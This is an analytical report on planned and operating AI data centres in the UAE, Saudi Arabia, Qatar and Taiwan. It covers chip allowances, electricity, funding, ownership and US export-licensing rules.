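In May 2026 Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said that the first chips had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He did not say how many. The chips reached the country seven months before Khazna announced that the campus buildings were complete, so some may have gone into storage or to other data centres.

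Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 Microsoft already had more than 21,000 Nvidia GPUs in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and was using them to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Microsoft plans to invest a total of $15.2 billion in the country.

G42's reported allowance would also be too small for the later phases. One gigawatt can power about 510,000 GB300s, which G42 would need five years to import at 100,000 a year. To fill Stargate UAE by 2028, the partners would need a larger allowance, chips imported by American companies, or newer chips that each draw more power. Epoch AI evidently expects newer chips, because it projects that computing power will grow eightfold from the first phase to the full gigawatt while electricity use grows fivefold.

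### Electricity and water

The 2025 announcement lists nuclear, solar and gas power for the completed campus. South Korea, already a partner in the UAE's nuclear programme, has agreed to help build a power grid for Stargate UAE, according to Semafor. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the whole campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Supplying that much would require new power stations or a lot of existing spare capacity.

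Gas supplies 68.3% of the UAE's electricity and nuclear power 22.9%, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* by Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026). They put emissions at 467.5 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Running the full 5 gigawatts all year on that mix would emit about 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A larger share of nuclear and solar power would reduce that total.

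Cooling is harder in a desert where temperatures reach 50°C. Syed and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 H100s in the UAE and found that evaporative cooling would use 34.3 million litres of water a year, and that immersing the equipment in liquid would use 98% less. Epoch AI lists the cooling method at Stargate UAE as unknown, so it is unclear whether these figures apply to that campus.

### Who owns the site and who will use it

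Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, the president's brother and the chairman of Abu Dhabi's council for AI policy. This makes it hard to separate the company's commercial interests from the state's.

G42 and Khazna are building the site, but American companies will run much of it. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025) names OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. The American network equipment company Cisco provides networking and security, and SoftBank is also a partner. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI will use them. G42 would then rent space to OpenAI and supply its chips, with little need to run frontier models itself.

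Core42, G42's cloud arm, serves Emirati customers. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes its partnership with Microsoft on a government plan to make the UAE the first "fully AI-native" state by 2027, using a sovereign cloud. MGX is an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 with G42 and Mubadala as founding partners. It invests Emirati money in AI companies and infrastructure, much of it abroad, and was one of the first investors in the American Stargate venture.

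The partners have not published how many megawatts of the campus will go to American users and how many to Emirati users. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that the campus's computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. Under the reported chip deal, G42 would get one-fifth of the chips, and most of the rest would presumably go to American companies. Talal Al Kaissi of G42 said the company was in "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about the remaining 4 gigawatts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) names Google and Microsoft among the companies in advanced talks.

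G42's fifth is a poor measure of how much Emiratis will use the campus, though. If OpenAI rents G42's chips, Emirati-owned hardware will serve an American company's customers around the region. Some of those customers will be Emirati, since OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* includes a plan to make ChatGPT available across the country. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. Emiratis could therefore use the campus heavily while depending on American firms to operate it.

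### G42's ties to China

American officials were wary of G42 because it had worked closely with Chinese companies. Its suppliers included Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, and it had invested in Chinese technology firms. They feared that these ties would lead to American chips being diverted to China.

In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep both American and Chinese partners. Early in 2024 the newspaper reported that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. The public evidence for these changes comes mostly from G42 and its partners, who had good reason to reassure Washington.

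In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a seat on the board. The two companies also signed an agreement, drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments, that set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The deal gave Microsoft a commercial interest in G42's good standing and placed a company that American officials already knew inside G42.

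In October 2025, the United States approved the first Nvidia exports under its new partnership with the UAE, but none of the chips were for the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 (The National, 2025). G42 received its own licence a month later. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has since said that the company spent more than two years building a track record with its American partners. G42 is also testing a system that would show American officials who is using its chips.

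The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for the chips. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, so cutting those ties was a significant concession. The deal is also the clearest effect of the export controls on the Emirati project, because the controls let Washington withhold the chips unless the UAE agreed to its terms.

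### Why the UAE wants the campus

The UAE is trying to earn more of its income outside the oil industry, and renting out computing power lets it use its gas, land and capital to sell a service abroad. Xiao presented AI services as a possible export business in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Exports are the best explanation for the size of the campus, because a country of around 11 million people is unlikely to need 5 gigawatts of AI computing for itself.

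The Gulf's cheap energy and capital make the plan plausible. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, argued in 2025 that both were becoming more valuable as American power grids reached their limits. American companies that cannot get enough electricity at home have a reason to rent space in Abu Dhabi, even if they would rather build in the United States.

The UAE also advertises its location. According to the 2025 announcement, nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres. Being close to so many potential users matters less for AI than for some other online services. A signal in optical fibre takes about 0.03 seconds to travel 3,200 kilometres and back, and about 0.13 seconds to travel 13,000 kilometres and back. A long answer from a language model takes several seconds to generate, so most users would hardly notice the difference.

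Arabic-language models, which the UAE was pursuing before the campus, are another reason for building it. The South China Morning Post describes the country's AI strategy as half investing in American technology firms and half exporting language models to markets that Western products serve poorly. But such models can be fairly small. Jais, an Arabic and English model that G42 and its partners released in 2023, had 13 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 26 gigabytes and fit on a single H100. Larger models and millions of users would need far more hardware, but Arabic models alone do not explain a 5-gigawatt campus.

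The UAE has also committed large sums in return for closer relations with Washington. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, about 2.6 times its annual economic output, and Xiao has promised to match what G42 builds at home with investment there, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. An ambassador would be expected to say that in Washington, but his claim is consistent with G42's break with its Chinese suppliers and the choice of American operators for Stargate UAE.

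## What is being built in Saudi Arabia and Qatar?

Saudi Arabia plans to have 3 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030. The main AI cluster confirmed to be running there in late 2026 probably draws about 25 megawatts, less than 1% of that target. Qatar started later and has US approval to import far more chips than it has room for.

### Humain's plans

Most of the Saudi plans belong to Humain, a company that the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched in May 2025. Humain builds data centres, rents out computing power and develops an Arabic language model called ALLaM. In November 2026 the state oil company Aramco took a 49% stake and PIF kept 51%, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). Aramco is due to pay the $2.6 billion during 2026 and is also contributing computing equipment and other digital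 assets.

In May 2025, Humain first planned to build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, with several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. The first phase was to be a cluster of 18,000 GB300s. At the roughly 1.9 kilowatts per chip used above for Abu Dhabi, those would draw about 35 megawatts.

In November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, Humain expanded its plans to up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, some of them in the United States (Middle East AI News, *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*). Together they would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. Humain also agreed to build a data centre of at least 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Humain's press release, *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, describes it as xAI's first large deployment outside the United States, to train future Grok models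 and serve users. A third agreement, with Amazon's cloud business, covered up to 150,000 chips in one facility, including Amazon's own Trainium chips (Amazon, *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure*, 2025).

The programme of October 2026 was much smaller and more specific. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes two phases. Installation of about 6,000 B300 chips, drawing 14 megawatts, is due to start before the end of 2026. Another 21,000 chips from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, would follow in mid-2027 and draw 70 megawatts, but the agreements for them were not yet final.

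These figures cannot reliably be added together. xAI is Humain's partner for the original 18,000 chips, so two announcements may include the same hardware. Humain has also not said whether the 84 megawatts count towards its earlier targets.

Humain has also raised its overall target. In September 2026 it was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Hancock's *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (2026). By November it was aiming for 3 gigawatts by 2030, which would require adding nearly 750 megawatts every year from 2027. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia, including those that do no AI work, had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026.

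### What is running

The clearest evidence of a working AI cluster comes from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. In November 2025, AMD (2025) announced a joint venture with Humain and Cisco. The venture was to start operating in 2026, with a first phase of 100 megawatts, and grow to as much as 1 gigawatt by 2030. On 31 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced that its MI355X chips were serving customers in Saudi Arabia.

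The venture therefore met its start date, though probably not at full size. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, expected the venture to install 13,000 AMD chips during 2026, according to MENA Startup Digest's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN Bring Largest AMD Inference Cluster Outside US Online*. If each chip draws about as much power as a GB300, together they would use 25 megawatts, a quarter of the first phase. The partners plan to add as much as 250 megawatts from the second half of 2027.

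It is unclear how many of Humain's 35,000 licensed Nvidia GB300s have arrived, or whether the first 18,000 are in use.

| Project | Announced size and date | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First Nvidia cluster | 18,000 chips, as the start of a five-year plan | Licensed; delivery unclear |
| Wider Nvidia plan | Up to 600,000 chips by late 2028, some in the United States | 35,000 licensed for Humain |
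| xAI data centre | At least 500 MW | Progress unclear |
| AMD and Cisco venture | 100 MW from 2026, up to 1 GW by 2030 | Running; 13,000 chips expected by the end of the year |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW by 2028 | Construction started on 100 MW, due in 2028 |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender in October |
| October 2026 Nvidia programme | 27,000 chips, 84 MW, by August 2027 | First 6,000 due to start; the rest subject to final agreements |

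### Why so little is running

Licensing explains the delay in 2025, because Humain could not receive its Nvidia chips until the Commerce Department approved them that November. It is a weaker explanation for 2026, because the original 18,000 chips and the 6,000 in the first phase of the October programme total 24,000, well under the 35,000 that Washington authorised. Conditions attached to the licence may still have slowed deliveries. The larger plans go beyond that authorisation, since 600,000 chips is 17 times the authorised number and the authorisation was for GB300s, not Vera Rubin chips.

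Construction is now a more likely limit. In February 2025 the Saudi developer DataVolt agreed to build data centres at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city, with a first stage of 1.5 gigawatts due to operate by 2028. DataVolt and Humain started building there in 2026, but they expect only 100 megawatts in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The plan for the whole campus is still 1.5 gigawatts. Martin (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* that DataVolt has been trying to shorten the schedule for its $1 billion data centre there.

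Other sites are further behind. In October 2026 Humain was still seeking a builder for its 100-megawatt Al-Saad data centre in Riyadh, a contract worth an estimated $1 billion (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). A month earlier it had chosen a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6-gigawatt campus, but on an "early contractor involvement" basis (MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026). This usually means the contractor helps plan the work before the design and price are final.

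The sites need grid connections too, and Humain has begun borrowing for them. On 8 November 2026 it signed two loans worth up to $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender known as Infra. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) breaks them down:

- up to $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts of computing
- up to $373 million for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt

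Nexithon Technologies interprets the loans as a bet that grid connections will replace chips as the main bottleneck. The loans are consistent with that, but also with Humain simply ordering the slowest parts first. Substations take years to build and chips lose value quickly, so it makes sense to buy the chips last.

Money may be the hardest problem for the 2030 target. At the $30 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt estimated for Stargate UAE, 3 gigawatts would cost between $90 billion and $115 billion. Aramco's cash, the two loans and a $2.5 billion fund that Humain hopes to raise add up to less than $6 billion, enough for 150 to 190 megawatts. Filling the Al-Saad building with 50,000 chips at $50,000 each would use up nearly all of Aramco's cash. Humain may not have to pay for all 3 gigawatts itself, because customers such as xAI and Amazon could buy their own chips, which make up most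 of the cost.

PIF is trying to spend less on its companies. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the fund had been explicit about this, and that Humain's planned stock market listing was partly about "funding discipline". Amin aims to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Davis pointed out that investors would then be buying shares in a half-built company with most of its spending still to come. So far, the new money has come largely from other parts of the Saudi state, with Aramco and Infra taking over some of the funding from PIF. Humain therefore still depends on the kingdom's finances and, through Aramco, more directly on oil.

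### Customers and suppliers

Most of the customers Humain has named are American. Besides xAI and Amazon, they include Luma, which develops AI video models. Amin said in November 2025 that Luma had contracted for the entire first 100 megawatts of the AMD venture (LexisNexis' *AMD, Cisco, and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture*). Of the 84 megawatts in the October 2026 programme, 50 are for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain's own cloud service would get 20 of the remaining 34 in 2027, and can rent those 20 megawatts to Saudi or foreign users.

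Humain also plans to use its investments to attract customers. It has proposed a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more, and Amin said the fund would back only companies that agreed to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ staff in the country. That may fill the data centres, but it makes demand harder to judge, because a start-up that rents Saudi computing power after Humain invests in it might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

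Humain buys from a wider range of chip designers than has been announced for the Abu Dhabi campus. AMD has called its Saudi site its largest inference cluster outside the United States (Middle East AI News), and Amazon may bring its Trainium chips. Qualcomm and Groq, also American, agreed in 2025 to supply inference chips for Saudi projects. Having several suppliers gives Humain some bargaining power over price and some protection against shortages at Nvidia. It does little to reduce Humain's dependence on Washington, because AMD's most powerful chips also far exceed the 4,800 TPP threshold and need a US licence.

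### Saudi Arabia's motives

Humain says it aims to become one of the world's leading exporters of AI, and its customer list is consistent with that aim. Saudi Arabia has cheap land and energy, and PIF exists to develop industries other than oil. Oxagon also has undersea cables to Europe and Africa, which would help it sell computing power there.

Humain's infrastructure also has domestic uses. Aramco plans to run AI applications for its oil and gas operations on it, and expects to earn money as a Humain shareholder. The Arabic model ALLaM serves the cultural aims of sovereign AI but, like the UAE's Arabic models, cannot explain the need for gigawatts of computing power.

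None of these motives depends on what Nvidia may sell in China, but US export controls do affect how Saudi Arabia pursues its plans. Mohammed Soliman, speaking this time as a director at the consultancy McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's, which lets the Emirati company receive advanced chips without individual licences. The Aramco deal doesn't support that reading, because Aramco is a Saudi state company and its stake gives American officials no new partner inside Humain. A New York listing or an American shareholder would be better evidence.

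Saudi Arabia and the UAE are selling much the same thing to much the same buyers, but they have organised it differently. Two Saudi state entities own Humain. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, in which Microsoft has a stake, and G42 has held early talks about selling a majority to American companies. Abu Dhabi has concentrated on one campus with OpenAI as its first user, while Humain has spread its plans over several sites, suppliers and customers, including OpenAI's rival xAI. The UAE is ahead in construction and has completed buildings for 200 megawatts, although Humain's AMD cluster was serving customers before anyone had announced that chips were in service at the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 had to give up Chinese suppliers and investments before it received American chips. Humain was founded in 2025, so American officials had less history to examine, but its new shareholder,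 Aramco, has also had Chinese interests. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that an Aramco venture fund had invested in Zhipu, a Chinese developer of language models.

### Qatar

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, owns an AI company called Qai. In December 2025, Qai formed a $20 billion partnership with the Canadian asset manager Brookfield to build AI infrastructure. La República's *Brookfield abrirá una oficina en Doha para ampliar su fuerte presencia* (2026) reports that the money is for projects in Qatar and that Brookfield is opening an office in Doha. At Abu Dhabi's costs, $20 billion would pay for 530 to 670 megawatts.

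In late November 2026 the United States approved the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centres in Qatar and the rest are for Qai. The limit applies through 2028, according to *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a compilation of news reports by the software company iFynx. The compilation also states that the security rules are still unpublished and that no one has yet reported a confirmed sale.

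If all 300,000 were GB300s, they would need about 580 megawatts. Current contracts in Qatar are much smaller. MEEZA, a Qatari data centre operator, recently signed a deal worth 444 million riyals (about $120 million) to supply 3.6 megawatts for cloud and AI work (Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal*), enough to power fewer than 2,000 GB300s. Qai is also installing chips with MEEZA (Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services*, 2026), but the number is unclear, as are the sites for the much larger centres that the approval would allow. Qatar is one of the world's largest gas exporters, so it should have enough fuel to generate the electricity. But it would have to build the data centres and their grid connections in about two years to use the full allowance by the end of 2028.

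The largest site that Qai has named is in England. In November 2026 its joint venture with Brookfield agreed to provide capital for a data centre of more than 1 gigawatt at Drax, a power station in Yorkshire (MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project*, 2026). Commercial operations are due to begin in early 2028. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put the United Kingdom in Tier 1, and chips for Drax do not count towards Qatar's 300,000. Qai can therefore invest in large-scale AI computing even if building in Qatar goes slowly, but the Drax site does little for a government that wants the hardware in its own country.

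## What is being built in Taiwan, and why is it smaller?

The largest AI data centres planned in Taiwan would draw 100 to 120 megawatts each, about one-fiftieth of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. They are smaller because Taiwan has less electricity to spare and is building mainly for its own companies and researchers, while the Gulf states plan to sell computing power to American firms. US licensing doesn't explain the difference, because most buyers in Taiwan need no licence for the chips.

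### The public programme

In July 2025 Premier Cho Jung-tai presented the Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects, a programme meant to generate more than NT$15 trillion ($510 billion) in economic value by 2040, according to Reuters' *Taiwan plans AI projects to boost economy by $510 billion* (2025). Data centres are only one part of the programme. Taipei Times (2025) lists robots, quantum technology and silicon photonics (chips that move data as light) alongside sovereign AI.

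President Lai Ching-te said the government would invest more than NT$100 billion (about $3.2 billion) in the programme (Taiwan Today, *President Lai attends opening of national cloud computing center*, 2025). Even if all of that went into data centres, it would pay for only about 85 to 105 megawatts at Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt. The cabinet has raised the programme's 2027 funding to NT$40.6 billion (DIGITIMES, *Taiwan lifts 2027 tech budget, studies new TTA site in BSTP*). But the opposition controls the legislature, which passed the 2026 budget only in August 2026, after a record delay and with NT$48 billion of cuts (Focus Taiwan).

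The main public site is a cloud computing centre in the southern city of Tainan. The National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC), a state research centre, opened it on 12 December 2025. NCHC's *Realizing Sovereign AI under the New Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects* (2025) gives an installed power capacity of 15 megawatts at the opening, but the Taipei Times reported that the site would have 15 megawatts of computing power by 2028.

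The two accounts most likely describe different things. The building can already take 15 megawatts of electricity, but NCHC has yet to install most of the computers that will use it. Its main supercomputer, Nano4, has 1,760 H200 chips and 144 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the whole machine needs around 2.5 megawatts before cooling, or about a sixth of the building's supply.

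Taiwanese manufacturers built Nano4 under a separate programme for the chip industry. The government's science council sought NT$5.42 billion for that programme in the budget it proposed in September 2025. The machine was in the building when Lai opened the centre, but NCHC didn't launch it until 1 June 2026. Users had a free month before commercial service began in July (NCHC, 2026).

A second public centre, at Shalun in Tainan, is due in 2029. NCHC expects its power capacity to reach 120 megawatts, but Taipei Times puts its computing at only 9.6 megawatts, and that of the two public centres combined at 23 megawatts. Most of the remaining capacity at Shalun is probably for companies, since NCHC plans to offer them power and space for their own systems. Shalun could therefore become one of Taiwan's largest AI sites even though the state would own only a small part of the hardware.

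### Foxconn's centres and the digital ministry's scheme

Foxconn, also known as Hon Hai, assembles many of the world's AI servers and has the largest private plans for AI data centres in Taiwan. In June 2024, well before the announcements of May 2025, the company said it would build a centre in the southern port of Kaohsiung by 2026, with 64 racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems, or 4,608 chips (Taipei Times, 2024).

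Some of that hardware exists. TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists two Foxconn machines in Kaohsiung. Judging by their core counts, the first, from 2024, has 128 H100s, and the second, from 2025, has 288 Blackwell chips. The second is equivalent to four of the 64 racks. Foxconn may have installed more, because owners choose which machines to submit.

In May 2025 Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, announced plans to build a much larger centre with Nvidia, targeting 100 megawatts. The Express Tribune's *Foxconn, Nvidia to build 100MW AI data centre* (2025) reports that he planned to start with 20 megawatts, add another 40, and build the rest as electricity became available. Jensen Huang said that Foxconn, Nvidia and the wider Taiwanese technology industry would all use it.

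Six months later Foxconn announced a $1.4 billion, 27-megawatt centre with 10,000 GB300 chips, apparently as the first step of this plan. Foxconn promised to have it ready in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Foxconn-Nvidia US$1.4 billion Taiwan supercomputing cluster to be ready by H1 2026*, but Shu and Chen give the second half in *Foxconn-Nvidia to build local AI compute center for SMEs*. In June 2026 Nvidia described the centre as still under construction, so Foxconn almost certainly missed the earlier date.

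Foxconn did open a smaller cluster on 31 July, when its subsidiary Visionbay.ai began renting out 5 megawatts of B300 chips. More than 90% of the capacity was already in use (Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai subsidiary begins commercial operations of 5MW AI cluster* (2026)). If each chip uses 2.3 kilowatts, as in Humain's B300 programme, the cluster has about 2,100 chips. It is the largest of its type in Taiwan, and its first customers signed long-term leases, according to CNA's *鴻海亞灣超算啟用 全台最大輝達HGX B300 AI集群營運* (2026).

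The government is also trying to attract other private builders. In April 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) invited companies to build, own and operate AI computing centres. Each centre must cost more than NT$300 million, excluding land, and perform at least 15 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second. About 224 H200s would meet the performance requirement, so the scheme is open to fairly small projects. Participating companies must give public bodies and academic researchers some computing power free or at a discount.

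Digital minister Lin Yi-jing said in September that he expected the scheme to add more than 10,000 GPUs' worth of capacity within a year, according to Focus Taiwan's *MODA project aims to boost private investment in computing power* (2026). That would take about 45 centres of the minimum size, or a few much larger ones.

| Project | Planned size | Target date | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
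| Tainan cloud centre | 15 MW | Computers to fill it by 2028 | Open since December 2025 |
| Nano4, inside the Tainan centre | 1,904 chips | None given | In service since June 2026 |
| Shalun | 9.6 MW of computing; up to 120 MW of power | 2029 | Planned |
| Foxconn's 2024 plan | 4,608 chips | 2026 | At least 288 Blackwell chips installed in 2025 |
| Foxconn's GB300 centre | 27 MW, 10,000 chips | First half of 2026 | Under construction in June 2026 |
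| Foxconn's B300 cluster | 5 MW, about 2,100 chips | None given | Open since July 2026 |
| Foxconn's full plan | 100 MW | None given | Depends on electricity supply |
| Digital ministry's scheme | More than 10,000 chips | September 2027 | Applications closed in May 2026 |

### Taiwan's chips compared with Japan's and South Korea's

Former digital minister Huang Yen-nun said in August 2026 that Taiwan had about 30,000 GPUs and Japan had about 40,000, while South Korea planned to buy 260,000 Nvidia chips by 2030. His successor, Lin, replied that the Korean purchases did not mean Taiwan was falling behind.

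The Korean figure is a plan, so it is weak evidence of who is ahead today. Taiwan also looks stronger relative to its population of 23 million, with about 1,300 GPUs per million people, roughly four times as many as Japan. South Korea would have about 5,000 per million if it bought all 260,000 chips. These figures count old and new chips equally, even though each generation can do much more than the last.

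Nano4 and the three Foxconn systems known to be installed have about 4,400 chips, or 15% of Huang's total for Taiwan. Most of Taiwan's AI chips must therefore be elsewhere, probably in the data centres of other companies and universities. Huang's total is still small compared with the Gulf plans, since Stargate UAE's first phase alone has enough power for about 100,000 GB300s.

### Electricity, land and customers

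Liu said Foxconn's plan was step-by-step because power is "a very critical resource in Taiwan", though he avoided the word "shortage". Taiwan had shut its last nuclear reactor days earlier. In 2024 the state utility, Taiwan Power Company, stopped approving new data centres above 5 megawatts in the north, which helps explain why the large projects are in Tainan and Kaohsiung.

Lin is less concerned, and said in September 2026 that electricity "should not be a problem". He may be right about his own scheme. Taiwan's electricity demand peaks at around 40 gigawatts, and 10,000 chips in a centre like Foxconn's need only 27 megawatts, less than 0.1% of that. Even 100 megawatts would be a small addition nationally, but it is difficult to deliver that much to one site through a local grid that chip factories and other industry also use. A 5-gigawatt campus would need the equivalent of about an eighth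 of Taiwan's peak demand.

Land is another obstacle to building on the Gulf's scale. The Abu Dhabi campus covers 26 square kilometres of desert, while most of Taiwan's flat land is on its crowded western side. Taiwan's digital ministry leaves companies to provide their own land or lease existing buildings, which favours small centres. But a 27-megawatt centre needs little land, so electricity is probably a bigger constraint than land on the projects planned so far.

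The projects in the UAE and Taiwan also differ in their intended customers. The UAE has half as many people as Taiwan but plans a far bigger site, because it expects American companies to use much of the computing power. No comparable foreign tenant has committed to Foxconn's 100-megawatt project. Shu and Chen describe the 27-megawatt centre as a service for small and medium-sized local firms. Visionbay.ai's leases show that there are customers in Taiwan for a 5-megawatt cluster, but are weak evidence of demand for a site 20 times larger.

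Taiwanese politicians also disagree about how much computing power the state should buy. Huang cited the Korean purchases as a reason to worry about Taiwan's capacity. Lin objected that if the government bought all the computing power and gave it to industry for free, this would distort the market and could harm the companies the government meant to help. Companies might well hesitate to invest in a data centre that had to compete with free computing power from the state.

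The argument against public purchase is weaker for universities and small firms that cannot pay commercial prices. In Taiwan, NCHC buys some machines itself and the ministry requires private builders to share some of theirs. This limits public spending, but the pace of building depends on how many companies expect to make a profit.

### What Taiwan wants from the centres

One aim is to build language models that reflect Taiwanese usage and sources. The science council is paying for computing power, encouraging developers to train on local texts, and trying to keep the data in Taiwan. Some companies are also contributing. The server maker Wistron will provide 2.4 million hours of computing in 2026 for Taiwan's first open-source language model (Lee, 2026, *Wistron backs Taiwan's sovereign AI effort with 2.4 million computing hours*). If each of those hours is an hour on one chip, the donation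 equals about 270 chips running for a year. National language models can thus make progress without a campus as large as those in the Gulf.

The government also wants Taiwanese companies to earn more from AI than they do by making hardware to other companies' designs. At the opening in Tainan, Lai said that Taiwan could not rely indefinitely on specifications set by foreign manufacturers, and called for domestic chips, networks and storage in future computing centres. Nano4 falls well short of that goal, because Taiwanese firms assembled it around Nvidia's processors. Lin argues that Taiwanese companies could also find work abroad, helping countries that want partners other than the United States and China to build their own AI systems.

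Resilience is the third aim. NCHC built the Tainan centre to withstand earthquakes, gave it backup power and connected it to undersea cable landing stations, so that it can back up communications in an emergency. The digital ministry requires the companies in its scheme to have off-site backups. A centre abroad might offer cheaper electricity, but it would be less useful to Taiwan if the cables were cut.

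### Making AI chips without hosting many

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Taiwanese companies assemble many of the servers that hold them. These manufacturers don't own most of the hardware they make. Nvidia designs the chips and sells them mainly to American cloud companies, which want the chips near their own power supplies and staff. According to Nvidia's accounts, about three-quarters of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese companies comes from orders for end customers in the United States and Europe.

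Taiwan's skill at making chips gives it no special advantage in hosting AI data centres, which depends more on cheap electricity and customers. Chip factories and data centres also compete for electricity.

Washington has pushed Taiwan to move some manufacturing to America. Under a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies will invest $250 billion in US manufacturing, and chipmakers that expand production there will pay lower tariffs, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. The $250 billion is almost 80 times the NT$100 billion that Lai promised for the ten AI projects, although it will come from private companies. Taiwan's biggest technology investments are therefore in factories, many of them abroad.

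### Do chips for Taiwan need a US licence?

In most cases, advanced chips do not need a US licence for export to Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists Taiwan in country groups A:6 and D:3. Group D:3 concerns chemical and biological weapons and does not trigger the licence requirement for advanced chips.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a high risk of diversion there, but not to Taiwan.

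Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR can cover even a chip that TSMC makes and Foxconn installs without its ever leaving Taiwan. Such a chip needs a licence only in certain cases:

- **Chinese owners.** The 2023 requirement for companies with Chinese parents covers their data centres everywhere, including in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this in May.
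- **Chinese customers.** Since November 2026, an exporter also needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H200s, fewer than half the H200s in Nano4. The rule exempts recommendation systems such as those of online shops.
- **Prohibited uses.** The catch-all controls on military and weapons uses apply in Taiwan as they do elsewhere.

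The Commerce Department can add countries to the list of destinations that require export licences, and it has threatened to add those whose governments tolerate evasion. Taiwan's exemption therefore depends partly on how well it polices its own companies. For now, a Taiwanese buyer has a clear advantage over Humain or G42 because it can plan a data centre without first asking Washington how many chips it may have.

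US controls affect Taiwan mainly as a chip manufacturer. According to the US House Select Committee on China, Huawei used a front company called Sophgo to obtain millions of processor dies, the silicon at the heart of a chip, from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. US rules now require chip factories to presume that certain advanced processors are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule left factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is located. Companies such as TSMC therefore have to do more of the work of checking customers.

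### Taiwan's own export controls

Taiwan has its own list of strategic high-tech goods, which covers products with possible military uses, and a list of foreign organisations that may be involved in weapons programmes. On 10 June 2025 its trade administration added 601 names to the list of organisations, including Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and some of their subsidiaries. It also added organisations in Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Myanmar, bringing the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).

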